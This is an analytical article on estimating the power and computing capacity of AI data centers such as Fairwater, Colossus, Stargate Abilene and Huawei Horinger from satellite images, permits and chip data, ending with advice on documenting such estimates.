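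The mistake is understandable because Fairwater's 172 fans are 20 feet (6.1 m) across, slightly larger than the tower fans in Omaha, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. But a tower evaporates water, which absorbs a great deal of heat, while a dry unit can only warm the air. According to the same article, Fairwater cools its water in a closed loop filled once, during construction. A loop that never needs refilling can't be evaporating its water, so the company's own description would have ruled out cooling towers for that loop.

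Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW. If all 172 fans serve that building, that is about 2.1 MW per fan, compared with 8.7 MW in the original calculation. The original result was three to four times too high, depending on whether it referred to IT or facility power.

An error of that size should almost never happen if the factor of 1.4 covers every kind of mistake. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80 percent of them within a factor of 1.4, fewer than one estimate in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of three or more. The quoted range is therefore better read as the error that remains after the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch AI caught this mistake because the answer was absurd, but a similar mistake on part of a mixed site might produce a believable number.

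Other evidence can appear to confirm such a mistake. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, where Fairwater stands. That is nearly 1.5 GW, but it covers all of Microsoft's expected load there, not one building. Epoch AI says the MISO figure isn't fully consistent with its own estimates either.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each Fairwater building at around a gigawatt and the whole site at 3.3 GW, with a warning that these estimates were more speculative than its others. The current figure for the first building implies a facility power of 440 to 520 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, about half the earlier estimate. The listing now relies on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and doesn't mention the cooling model.

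Epoch AI's model does not cover standard Amazon halls because they have no obvious fans outside to count. A researcher who assumed that no visible fans meant no cooling would estimate almost no power for them. Estimates for these buildings have to rely on electrical equipment and documents instead. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space.

An estimate can double-count cooling capacity if the image was taken while a site was replacing equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers from its first Memphis site by September 2025 while adding large cooling towers. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. An image from the months in between shows both chillers and towers, and adding their capacities would count some of the cooling twice.

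The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Epoch AI's calculations at this site and considers it consistent with the expected 300 MW. The range is wide enough to also be consistent with 220 MW or 480 MW.

### Generators and air permits

Backup generators provide another way to estimate power. A site that wants to keep everything running through a grid failure needs enough of them for its full load, so

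facility power ≈ (number of generators − spares) × capacity of each

The site has 40 generators of 3 MW each, four of them spares, so it can support about 108 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that leaves 90 MW for IT equipment.

An analyst can usually count generators from above but can't see their capacity. An air permit normally gives both. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Their total capacity would be 476 MW at 2 MW each, or 714 MW at 3 MW each. An analyst with only an image would have to measure the generator enclosures to choose between those figures.

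A permit describes the owner's plan, which may change before the generators arrive. Counting the generators in a recent image can show whether it did. Even an accurate count can understate peak power, because some owners back up only part of their load. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

Estimating the planned capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from its gas plant would understate it by a factor of more than three. In its *Impact Report 2024*, Crusoe, the campus's developer, describes a 1.2 GW site with a 350 MW gas plant, which would speed up the start of operations and later serve as backup. Cleanview, using permit documents, puts the turbines' initial capacity at 360 MW.

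### The substations at Colossus

A substation must be able to carry all the power a site draws from the grid, so its capacity is a useful upper limit on that draw. Capacity in megawatts is difficult to estimate from an image, and the best evidence for it is usually a statement from the utility.

In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, labeled a Google Earth image of the first Colossus site, giving 8 MW for an existing substation northeast of the building and 150 MW for a future one to the northwest. In an October 2025 image, a third substation, to the southeast, was roughly as large as the northwestern one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

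The Federation supports this with a May 2025 statement from the utility that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a new substation was under construction to provide it. The figure is consistent with the Federation's estimate, but it was already public five months before the image was taken, so this was not a blind test of estimating power from a substation's size.

According to the May statement, xAI was also receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the northwestern one. Its total supply at the time was 150 MW, so 142 MW probably describes how much power it was allowed to take from the northwestern substation, which may have been able to deliver the full 150 MW. This would be a simpler explanation for the difference between 142 and 150 MW than the Federation's, which is that the method is only approximately accurate.

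Comparing substation areas worked at Colossus partly because the same utility built both large substations for the same customer at about the same time. In general, a substation's area also depends on how much room the builder left for expansion and on its voltage, since higher voltages need wider gaps between conductors. The number and size of the transformers are a better guide to capacity, although one of them may be a spare.

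A finished substation may not be supplying power yet. At Colossus, the third substation looked complete on September 17, 2025, but didn't appear to be connected to the building. An image from February 11, 2026 shows red cables running between the two. Epoch AI puts the start of supply on November 7, because the utility had expected it that fall. Adding 150 MW to the estimate as soon as the substation looked finished would have been too early by at least weeks, and perhaps by several months.

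Cleanview estimates the site's total power supply at roughly 500 MW, with 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW. Anthropic, which rents all of the site's computing capacity, gives a figure of more than 300 MW, which is presumably also IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate implies a facility power of 408 to 476 MW, which is within Cleanview's total but well above what the grid supplies.

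If those estimates are right, the site can't run at full load on grid power alone, which makes it harder to accept the Greater Memphis Chamber's description of the permitted turbines as emergency backup. But the turbines don't necessarily run every day, because data centers usually consume less than their full capacity. Epoch AI says that average consumption at the data centers it covers is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At Colossus this would be between 245 and 381 MW, so the grid might or might not be enough on an average day.

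### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Epoch AI compared six sources for the power of Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight similar buildings. Their figures for facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Its methodology doesn't list the six values, but describes them as a mix of direct reports of power capacity and results from the cooling and chip models. The main public evidence gives these figures:

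| Evidence | Calculation | MW per building | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the campus | 1,200 / 8 | 150 | Crusoe |
| Capacity of the first phase | 200 / 2 | at least 100 | Crusoe |
| Two substations | (200 + 1,000) / 8 | 150 | Epoch AI's listing, which cites a construction company's profile |
| Gas plant | 350 / 8 | 44 | Crusoe |
| Six buildings delivered | 618 / 6 | 103 | Oracle |

The Oracle figure is from September 2026, so it wasn't part of the original comparison. The gas plant is in the table only to show how misleading partial generation can be.

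The first two rows come from the same press release, reproduced in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), yet they differ by up to 50 percent. Larger buildings in the second phase can't explain this, because the first two buildings total 980,000 square feet, or 490,000 each, and all eight average about 500,000. Crusoe was probably giving IT power for the first phase and facility power for the whole campus, in which case an average of the two numbers would be neither IT power nor facility power.

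The same ambiguity led to a correction in April 2026. Oracle had posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* interprets this as IT power, equivalent to about 300 MW of facility power, and concludes that only two buildings were running. Confusing IT power with facility power can therefore cause an error as large as the cooling model's usual error.

Epoch AI's 147 MW looks like a facility-power figure calculated from IT power. Until October 2026, the listing projected 843 MW of IT power for the eight buildings, or about 105 MW each. Multiplying 105 MW by the default PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW. If Epoch AI calculated the figure this way, it depends on the default PUE as well as on the six sources.

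Six sources that agree are convincing only if they could have disagreed. If each has a typical error of 20 percent and they are all independent, the error of their average is

20% / √6 ≈ 8%

If only two of the six estimates are independent, the error is 20% / √2, or about 14%.

Several of the Abilene estimates probably originate with Crusoe. The campus total comes from the company, and the chip-based estimate (explained in the next section) starts with the 50,000 chips per building that Crusoe disclosed, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The air permit application is for Crusoe's own buildings, and engineers would have sized the substations for the load that Crusoe planned. If Crusoe had overstated its plans, most of these estimates would have been too high.

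The chillers are the best independent evidence, because an analyst can count them without relying on anything the company has said. But Epoch AI used reference data to calibrate its conversion from fans to megawatts. If Abilene was one of the reference sites, the cooling estimate agrees with the other estimates partly because Epoch AI fitted the conversion to Abilene. The six sources probably provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

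The choice of 147 MW also involved judgment. It is 8 MW above the lowest estimate and 43 MW below the highest, while the midpoint would have been about 165 MW. Epoch AI evidently trusted some sources more than others, which is reasonable when one is a direct report and another is a model with a large error. But nobody else can reproduce the choice without the individual values and weights.

Later evidence supports the lower end of the range. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk as saying that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total capacity. That is 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus. Epoch AI notes that the per-building figure matches the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI lowered its projection from 843 to 824 MW on October 28,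 according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Oracle owns the chips and made the statement to investors, so it had good reason to be accurate. But 618 is exactly six times 103, which suggests that Magouyrk was adding up the buildings' design capacity rather than reporting a meter reading. Oracle may have taken that capacity from its agreement with Crusoe, in which case its figure is not independent of Crusoe's.

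With the default peak PUE of 1.4, 103 MW of IT power gives 144 MW of facility power, close to Epoch AI's 147 MW. Crusoe's 1.2 GW for the campus would imply a ratio of facility to IT power of 1,200 / 824, or about 1.46. The facility power estimates therefore differ by only a few percent if Oracle's megawatts are IT power, which is unclear from the quoted statement. If they were facility power, the campus would have about two thirds of the capacity that Crusoe announced.

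The 200 MW substation is harder to reconcile with these figures. Epoch AI's listing describes it as enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at full load. Even their average consumption could exceed 200 MW, since they would use 176 to 235 MW at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The substation's expansion in 2024 may have raised its capacity, or the gas turbines may supply the rest.

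## From megawatts to chips

To turn IT power into a number of chips, an analyst divides it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other IT equipment. Denain described the same order of work to 404 Media: Epoch AI first estimates power, then relates it to computing and cost. The formula in Epoch AI's methodology is

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

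Chip power is the power rating on a single AI chip's data sheet. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead accounts for the power used by IT equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, and Epoch AI uses that figure for other makers' servers too.

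Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 W. With the combined factor, each chip needs 700 × 1.74, or 1,218 W, so

100,000,000 W / 1,218 W ≈ 82,000 chips

That is probably too many, because the factor of 1.74 comes from a newer server. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Adding the IT overhead gives 1,454 W, so 100 MW supports only about 69,000 chips. Epoch AI avoids this error by calculating the server overhead of Nvidia chips from their data sheets.

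### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips means little without their speed, so Epoch AI converts it into H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The H100's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3.958 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and most training runs don't use it. Epoch AI therefore halves the figure. An analyst who doesn't halve the quoted speed of another Nvidia chip in the same way will overstate a site's computing power by a factor of two.

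Cottier and Bye put Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100e each. The table applies the formula to 100 MW, using the factor of 1.74 except in the second row.

| Chip | Chip power | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,218 W | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| H100, DGX server | 700 W | 1,454 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| B200, GB200 rack | 1,200 W | 2,088 W | 48,000 | 120,000 |
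| B300, GB300 rack | 1,400 W | 2,436 W | 41,000 | 103,000 |

The B300 is newer than the B200 but has a lower H100e value, because its main speed gain is with 4-bit numbers, which H100e doesn't count. Epoch AI chose an 8-bit measure because it suits training, and expects that operators are more likely to use formats such as 4-bit integers for inference (running a finished model for users). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions that peak operations don't fully determine performance. Two sites with equal H100e can perform very differently if one has slower memory or a worse network between its chips.

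When the number of chips is known, the same formula can be used to calculate power. Epoch AI considers this calculation more trustworthy than the cooling model, though chip counts are harder to get. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips for each building in Abilene. At 2,088 W per chip, each building needs 104 MW of IT power, close to the 103 MW that Oracle reported.

Nvidia's product names make this calculation easy to get wrong. A GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 100,000 chips, which would need 209 MW. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean 50,000 B200s, and only that reading is consistent with the power at Abilene.

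### How much depends on the chip

The choice of chip can greatly change an estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI attributes 79 MW of IT power to each of the five buildings on Google's Omaha campus, but very different amounts of computing.

| Building | Start of operation | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
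| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 from the same power, entirely because of the chips that Epoch AI expects Google to install. Construction of Buildings 4 and 5 hadn't begun in May 2026, so Epoch AI has to forecast both the buildings and their chips. Today's total also depends on the assumed chips. If Google had filled Building 3 with the same mix of chips as Building 2, the campus would now have 136,000 H100e instead of 199,000.

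Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from its estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's chips, TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s.

Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Using those figures to identify the chips in the same buildings would be circular, so Epoch AI relies on the independent parts of the ownership data. The costs in its listings don't help identify the chips either, because it calculates them at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power regardless of the hardware.

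When an analyst knows the chip supplier but not the chip model, averaging over the supplier's recent sales is safer than guessing a single model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes this approach for OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips. It converts the megawatts added each year into a number of chips, using that year's mix of Nvidia sales and the power each model needs in a typical server. For example, with equal numbers of H100s and B200s, the average chip needs 1,653 W, so 100 MW supports about 60,000 chips.

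Assumptions about chips also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power every ten months since mid-2024. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so computing per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. Misjudging the age of the chips by a year can cause as large an error as the cooling model usually does.

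The next table compares whole sites. It includes a second Chinese campus, from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Lancaster | 137 MW | 87,000 | 640 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| CoreWeave Chester | 82 MW | 88,000 | 1,070 |
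| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | 1,140 |

These figures are not all for the same date. Horinger's has applied since August 18, 2026, and Omaha's since Building 3's estimated opening on June 30. The figures for Lancaster, Chester and Eagle Mountain are each for the date of a particular satellite image, so they are useful for comparing computing per megawatt but not for ranking the sites today.

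The chip alone doesn't determine the number of H100e per MW. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C at both Chinese sites, yet VNET's ratio is 17 percent higher than Horinger's. Horinger's few older chips explain little of the difference, because its buildings with only 910Cs also have 480 to 490 H100e per MW. The rest must come from other assumptions, perhaps the power each server needs.

### The range for a site read as 100 MW

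Suppose an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that a site has 100 MW of IT power, but knows nothing about its chips. Four times out of five, the true power is within a factor of 1.4, or between 71 and 140 MW. Combining that with the lowest and highest ratios in the table gives

lowest: 71.4 MW × 476 H100e per MW ≈ 34,000 H100e

highest: 140 MW × 1,135 H100e per MW ≈ 159,000 H100e

The highest figure is 4.7 times the lowest. The power error accounts for a factor of 2, and the unknown chip for another 2.4.

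The estimate reaches either end of the range only if both errors are at their limits in the same direction. If the errors are independent and the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is an 80 percent chance that the site has between about 46,000 and 118,000 H100e, which is still a 2.6-fold range.

But the ratios come from only six sites, and other sites could fall outside their range. At the ratio for Omaha's Building 3, a 140 MW site would have almost 200,000 H100e. The lower end also assumes full racks. The cooling visible at Horinger's three operating buildings could support about 224 MW, but Epoch AI reduced this to 170 MW to account for empty racks before calculating the site's computing capacity. Horinger has only about 360 H100e per megawatt of visible cooling capacity, which lowers the bottom of the range to 26,000 H100e.

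Identifying the chip is a cheaper way to narrow the range than buying a sharper image. If a company filing shows that the site has the same chips as Eagle Mountain, the range becomes 81,000 to 159,000 H100e, and the only remaining error is in the power estimate.

### What no outside image shows

The chip model is one of several unknowns in estimating installed compute and its use from IT power. Other evidence can narrow each unknown, but it has its own weaknesses.

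| Unknown | Evidence that narrows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Chip sales, ownership estimates, company filings | Depends on the assumed delay between sale and use |
| Filled and empty racks | Reported occupancy | Often covers a whole district |
| AI or other servers | Cooling relative to floor area, product documents | A well-cooled hall can hold ordinary servers |
| Workload | Company statements, press reports | Can change without any visible work |
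| User | Contracts, filings, announcements | Terms are often secret |

Empty racks are a particular problem in China. Epoch AI's 76 percent occupancy rate for Horinger covers the whole district, and Huawei's AI halls may be fuller or emptier than the average. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) treats the common view that Chinese data centers are empty as a lazy assumption. It also notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Occupancy is a share of capacity, so a poor capacity estimate produces a poor occupancy rate. These are the opening claims of a paid product, but the spread in the estimates is a good reason to distrust national vacancy figures.

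Images are more helpful for separating AI halls from ordinary ones. The three-story buildings in Horinger's North Zone are nearly identical to those in the other two zones but have far less cooling on their roofs. In an image from August 18, 2026, one North building has three cooling towers and several small chillers, while its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye exclude the zone because AI servers would need far more cooling. They also checked that the equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, which makes it unlikely that crews were still installing it.

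A well-cooled hall could still contain servers that aren't for AI. For the West and South Zones, Cottier and Bye rely on Huawei documents that mention "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. They conclude that a large portion of the campus is for AI, though it probably also serves other customers.

Satellite images can't show what workload a data center will run, even when the building is plainly for AI. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. The report gives the chip model, quantity, user and workload, none of which a satellite could record. But it relies on unnamed sources and describes a plan that depends on Huawei's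 production, so analysts still need images of the site to check whether the building exists.

A data center's user can change while the building stays the same. xAI built the first Colossus data center, but Anthropic now rents all of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI marks some of the users it lists as guesses, describing ByteDance as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus and Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as "speculative". ChinaTalk argues that to learn how China uses computing, the US government needs something like a Know Your Customer scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting their chips. The records from these checks would identify tenants directly, but outside researchers might not see them.

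### Horinger's 7 percent

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's Horinger campus has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. They count each 910C as 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures. Their estimate for the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

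Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, or roughly 1.13 million H100e. The gap has two parts:

power: 946 MW / 170 MW ≈ 5.6

computing per megawatt: 1,200 / 476 ≈ 2.5

The factor of 14 is the difference in power multiplied by the difference in computing per megawatt. The power estimate for the Huawei side is based on images and the occupancy rate, and the estimate for Colossus 2 is based on images, the cooling model and company disclosures. The estimated difference in computing per megawatt is based almost entirely on data sheets and sales records.

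The next table changes one input at a time and leaves Colossus 2 as it is.

| Change at Horinger | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81,000 | 7% |
| All racks full | 107,000 | 9% |
| True power 1.4 times the estimate | 113,000 | 10% |
| Estimate 1.4 times the true power | 58,000 | 5% |
| Building 5 not yet running | 41,000 | 4% |
| B200s instead of Ascend chips | 203,000 | 18% |

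Even if Horinger had full racks, used only B200s and drew 1.4 times the estimated power, it would have about a third of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The images are therefore enough to show that Horinger is much smaller, provided the power estimate for Colossus 2 is roughly right. Narrowing the estimate from "less than a third" to 7 percent requires the evidence about chips and occupancy.

Comparing Horinger with a site other than Colossus 2 wouldn't change the result much, either. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene as the next largest site, with 1.02 million H100e, and Horinger has about 8 percent of that.

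Epoch AI infers the type of chip at Horinger from sales. It assumes a delay of four months between sale and deployment, a little longer than its usual quarter. It considers Building 1 operational from June 2025, so it assumes the chips were sold around February 2025 and are mostly 910Cs with some 910Bs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and projects 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the delay were eight months, Building 1's chips would date from when Huawei was shipping mostly 910Bs. The effect would be limited, because Building 1 accounts for only 19,000 of the 81,000 H100e.

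Sales also provide a check on the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would account for a little over a tenth of them. That share is plausible for Huawei's own flagship campus, but half that share would be equally plausible, so this check can only rule out estimates that are far too high.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's 910C system, close to the factor of 2.5 above. But both comparisons rely on peak speeds, not on what the chips achieve in a real training run.

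The 7 percent figure also covers only one campus, not China's position as a whole. Cottier and Bye write that VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's Wuhu campus are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. "Slightly" understates the difference for VNET, whose campus is listed with one and a half times Horinger's computing capacity, or about 11 percent of Colossus 2's.

Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger's Building 6, which it expects to open in February 2028, starts from the number of chips. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI accelerators from the Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes they will be the 950DT version because of the timing, and applies the 76 percent occupancy rate. The resulting 76,000 chips would add about 37,000 H100e, so each is equivalent to roughly half an H100, less than a 910C. Building 6 would have only about 270 H100e per MW, so an analyst who assumed that newer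 chips always mean more computing per megawatt would badly overestimate its capacity. At half an H100 each, DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would provide about as much computing as Horinger has now.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that images could reveal much about the number of chips at a site, their type or their power use. Their objection applies to sites like Horinger. Both researchers also worked on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which instead uses a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, compiled systematically from public data.

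The Federation replies that images are valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction, and for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI makes its case mainly through its database. When it launched the database in November 2025, Epoch AI contrasted it with its earlier work on GPU clusters, which relied mostly on company disclosures and media reports. It wrote that satellite images and permits would "independently verify capacity and construction progress".

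The Federation and Epoch AI agree on more than their exchange suggests. Neither claims that an image shows chips. The Federation concedes that imagery can't reveal racks or what happens inside, and concludes that it is suited for verifying construction and infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute". Epoch AI takes its chip types from ownership estimates and company statements. They also don't claim to measure energy use from an ordinary satellite image. The Federation describes the results of the cooling model as approximations of capacity, not exact measurements of energy use.

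The Federation and Epoch AI differ somewhat on how useful it is to know a site's capacity when the chips are hidden, and on whether other records can fill in the missing information. The Federation gives only broad estimates of capacity, while Epoch AI also publishes a figure for each site in H100 equivalents (H100e).

The evidence since 2024 favors the Federation and Epoch AI on capacity. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is accurate enough to distinguish a 170 MW campus from a 946 MW one, and it doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. On chips, Heim and Pilz were right about the images, as Omaha's identical power figures show. Whether the images are still helpful depends on the owner. For Google or Microsoft, sales and ownership records narrow the choice to one or two generations of chips, and the combined estimate is good enough to compare large sites.

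Their objection is strongest for a hidden site, or for one whose owner may be evading export controls, because the records are missing or false. A 100 MW hall would have about 48,000 H100e if filled with Ascend 910Cs and about 120,000 if filled with smuggled B200s. The cooling plant could look the same either way, so a government looking for smuggled chips would learn more from shipping records or an inspection than from another satellite image.

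## Recording the analysis so that others can check it

Anyone who disputes an estimate needs to find the step they disagree with. Two analysts who get 70 MW and 90 MW for the same building may have used images from different months, counted different boxes or assumed different capacities per box, and the final figures won't show which. A good record lets a second analyst repeat each step separately, from the choice of image to the last multiplication.

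### A specimen record

The record below is for Hall 3, a hypothetical building in Texas. Its images and measurements are also fictional, but the sun angles are correct for the time and place.

| Item | Entry for Hall 3 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Question | How many chillers were in place on September 10, 2026, and how much IT power could they support? |
| Main image | Catalog number EX-0910-A, 30 cm commercial satellite, bought from the archive |
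| Acquisition time | September 10, 2026, 17:20 UTC |
| Viewing angle | 15° off-nadir, satellite to the east (azimuth 100°), pixels up to 32 cm |
| Sun | Elevation 57.4°, azimuth 144.7° |
| Processing | By the seller: terrain correction, color blended with black and white. By the analyst: shaded areas brightened |
| File | Original kept unaltered with its hash; all marks are on a copy |
| Coordinates | 32.50120, −99.00340 (latitude, longitude, WGS-84), southwest corner of the hall at ground level |
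| Alignment | Shifted 3 m west to fit the July 3 image at four road junctions; remaining error about 1 m |
| Ground photograph | Posted September 12; camera 140 m south of the hall, to within 5 m; hall height 15 m |
| Matched features | Pylon (1), gatepost (2), road bend (3) and substation frame (4), numbered on both pictures |
| Rejected locations | Hall 1, same design: road bends the other way. Hall 2, same design: no substation in that direction |
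| Roof | Last absent April 7, first present April 22, both Sentinel-2 at 17:14 UTC; clouds on April 12 and 17 |
| First chillers | Last absent July 3, 17:31 UTC; first present August 21, 17:26 UTC; both 30 cm |
| Counting rule | One chiller is one box with its own complete grid of fans; a pad is "absent" only if its bare surface is visible |
| Count | 50 pads: 46 present, 1 absent, 3 not visible, so 46 to 49 chillers |
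| Identification | Air-cooled: 24 small fans per box, distinct on 31 boxes and in the ground photograph |
| Blind recount | Second analyst marked 45 of the same 46 chillers and no others; the disputed one is in shade |
| Inputs | 1.7 MW per chiller (from fan count), cooling overhead 1.1 (assumed), peak PUE 1.2 (assumed) |
| IT power | 46 × 1.7 / 1.1 = 71 MW, or 76 MW if all three hidden pads hold chillers |
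| Facility power | 85 to 91 MW |
| Likely range of IT power | 51 to 106 MW, allowing a factor of 1.4 for the cooling model |
| Not established | Whether the hall is running; type and number of chips |
| Revisions | Version 2, October 3: cooling overhead changed from 1.2 to 1.1, raising IT power from 65 to 71 MW |

The times are in UTC, the world's reference time, because local times lead to mistakes. Someone who read 17:20 as Texas summer time, which is five hours behind UTC, would expect the sun to be about 30 degrees above the horizon and the hall's shadow to be 26 m long, but the actual shadow would be 9.6 m long. A second analyst can catch the mistake using only the coordinates, the time, the hall's height and a ruler.

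Three of the pads aren't visible because of the viewing angle. At 15 degrees off-nadir, a 15 m tall hall hides a strip about 4 m wide on the side away from the satellite. Someone with an image taken from the west could fill in those three entries without recounting the other 47.

Separating the inputs from the result has a similar advantage. If the manufacturer's data sheet turns out to give 1.5 MW per chiller, the IT power falls from 71 to 63 MW, but the chiller count stays the same. With the list of cloudy days, the second analyst doesn't need to search for Sentinel-2 images that would narrow the roof's 15-day interval.

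### What the Berkeley Protocol covers

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) sets a standard for keeping such records. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, for people who use public information to investigate war crimes and other human rights abuses. Data-center researchers don't have to follow it, but much of it applies to their work.

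OHCHR's minimum standard for using online material as evidence in court is to save the web address, the page's source code and a full-page capture with the date and time. OHCHR also recommends saving the metadata, the collector's name and a hash, which is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash. Investigators should keep the original untouched, work on a copy and document every alteration, including any cropping, brightening or shifting of a satellite image.

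A hash is good evidence that a file hasn't changed since someone collected it. It is less useful for comparing two purchases of the same satellite image, because the seller may crop or process each order differently, and the files will then have different hashes. Analysts need the catalog number to establish that both files come from the same image.

OHCHR also asks for reports that describe the methods well enough for others to replicate them, identify gaps and include evidence against their conclusions. In geolocation, that evidence includes any rejected location that matched almost as well as the chosen one. OHCHR considers it unduly burdensome to record every search result, so investigators don't have to. By the same reasoning, an analyst can list only the serious candidates and leave out the hundreds of fields in a county that were obviously not data centers.

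The guidance on geolocation and chronolocation gives only a definition and an example of each, such as using the length of shadows to work out the time of day. It doesn't specify how many features must match, how much error is acceptable or how to write a dating interval. The chapters on investigation and reporting also have no rules for counting equipment or estimating its capacity. An analyst could have preserved the image of Microsoft's Fairwater data center perfectly and still have estimated 1.5 GW by mistaking its condensers for cooling towers.

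Analysts can record an uncertain count as a range, such as "46 to 49 chillers". A form for mass-grave investigations, in material from Bournemouth University, takes the same approach, with separate spaces for lower and upper figures for the number of victims, the time of death and the date of the grave.

### Current practice

The Federation of American Scientists captions its satellite images of data centers with a date, coordinates and the rights holder. Each close-up of Colossus has its own coordinates, so a reader can find the cooling towers and the chillers, which are about 330 m apart, without guessing which row the text refers to.

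The caption for the Memphis utility's annotated map of the substations gives July 9, 2024 as the map's date and April 17, 2023 as the date of the underlying image, which was taken more than a year before local officials announced xAI's project. Anyone who mistook the map's date for the image's would conclude that xAI had barely touched the site by July 2024. The copyright year is also an unreliable guide to when an image was taken, since the Federation's image of Ajman from May 3, 2024 has a 2025 copyright notice.

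The captions don't include the time of day, the catalog number or the viewing and sun angles. These omissions matter little for the Google Earth images, because a reader can enter the coordinates, choose the date and see the same image for free, as long as Google keeps it online. They matter more for the Airbus images of Colossus, which came through a reseller, because a reader who wants to buy the same image needs its catalog number.

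Epoch AI publishes more of its calculations. Its methodology includes the formulas and default values, and links to a spreadsheet of the cooling model's errors and a notebook with the coverage estimate. Colored outlines on its images mark the equipment it has identified. It also describes the Fairwater mistake, which can help others avoid it.

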